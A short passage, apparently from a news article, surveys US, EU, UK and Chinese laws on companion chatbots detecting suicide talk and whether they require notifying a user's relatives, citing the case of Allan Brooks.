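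Hanson counts nearly a dozen US states with recent laws requiring companion chatbots to detect talk of suicide or self-harm and direct users to crisis services. California's and New York's laws are already in force, and Oregon's and Washington's take effect on 1 January 2027. None of these four laws appears to require a company to tell an adult user's friend or relative. The European Union's AI Act and Britain's Online Safety Act don't appear to require it either.

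Even under the Chinese law, Allan Brooks's family would probably not have been notified, because he was using a general-purpose assistant and for most of his spiral he was neither suicidal nor losing large sums of money.
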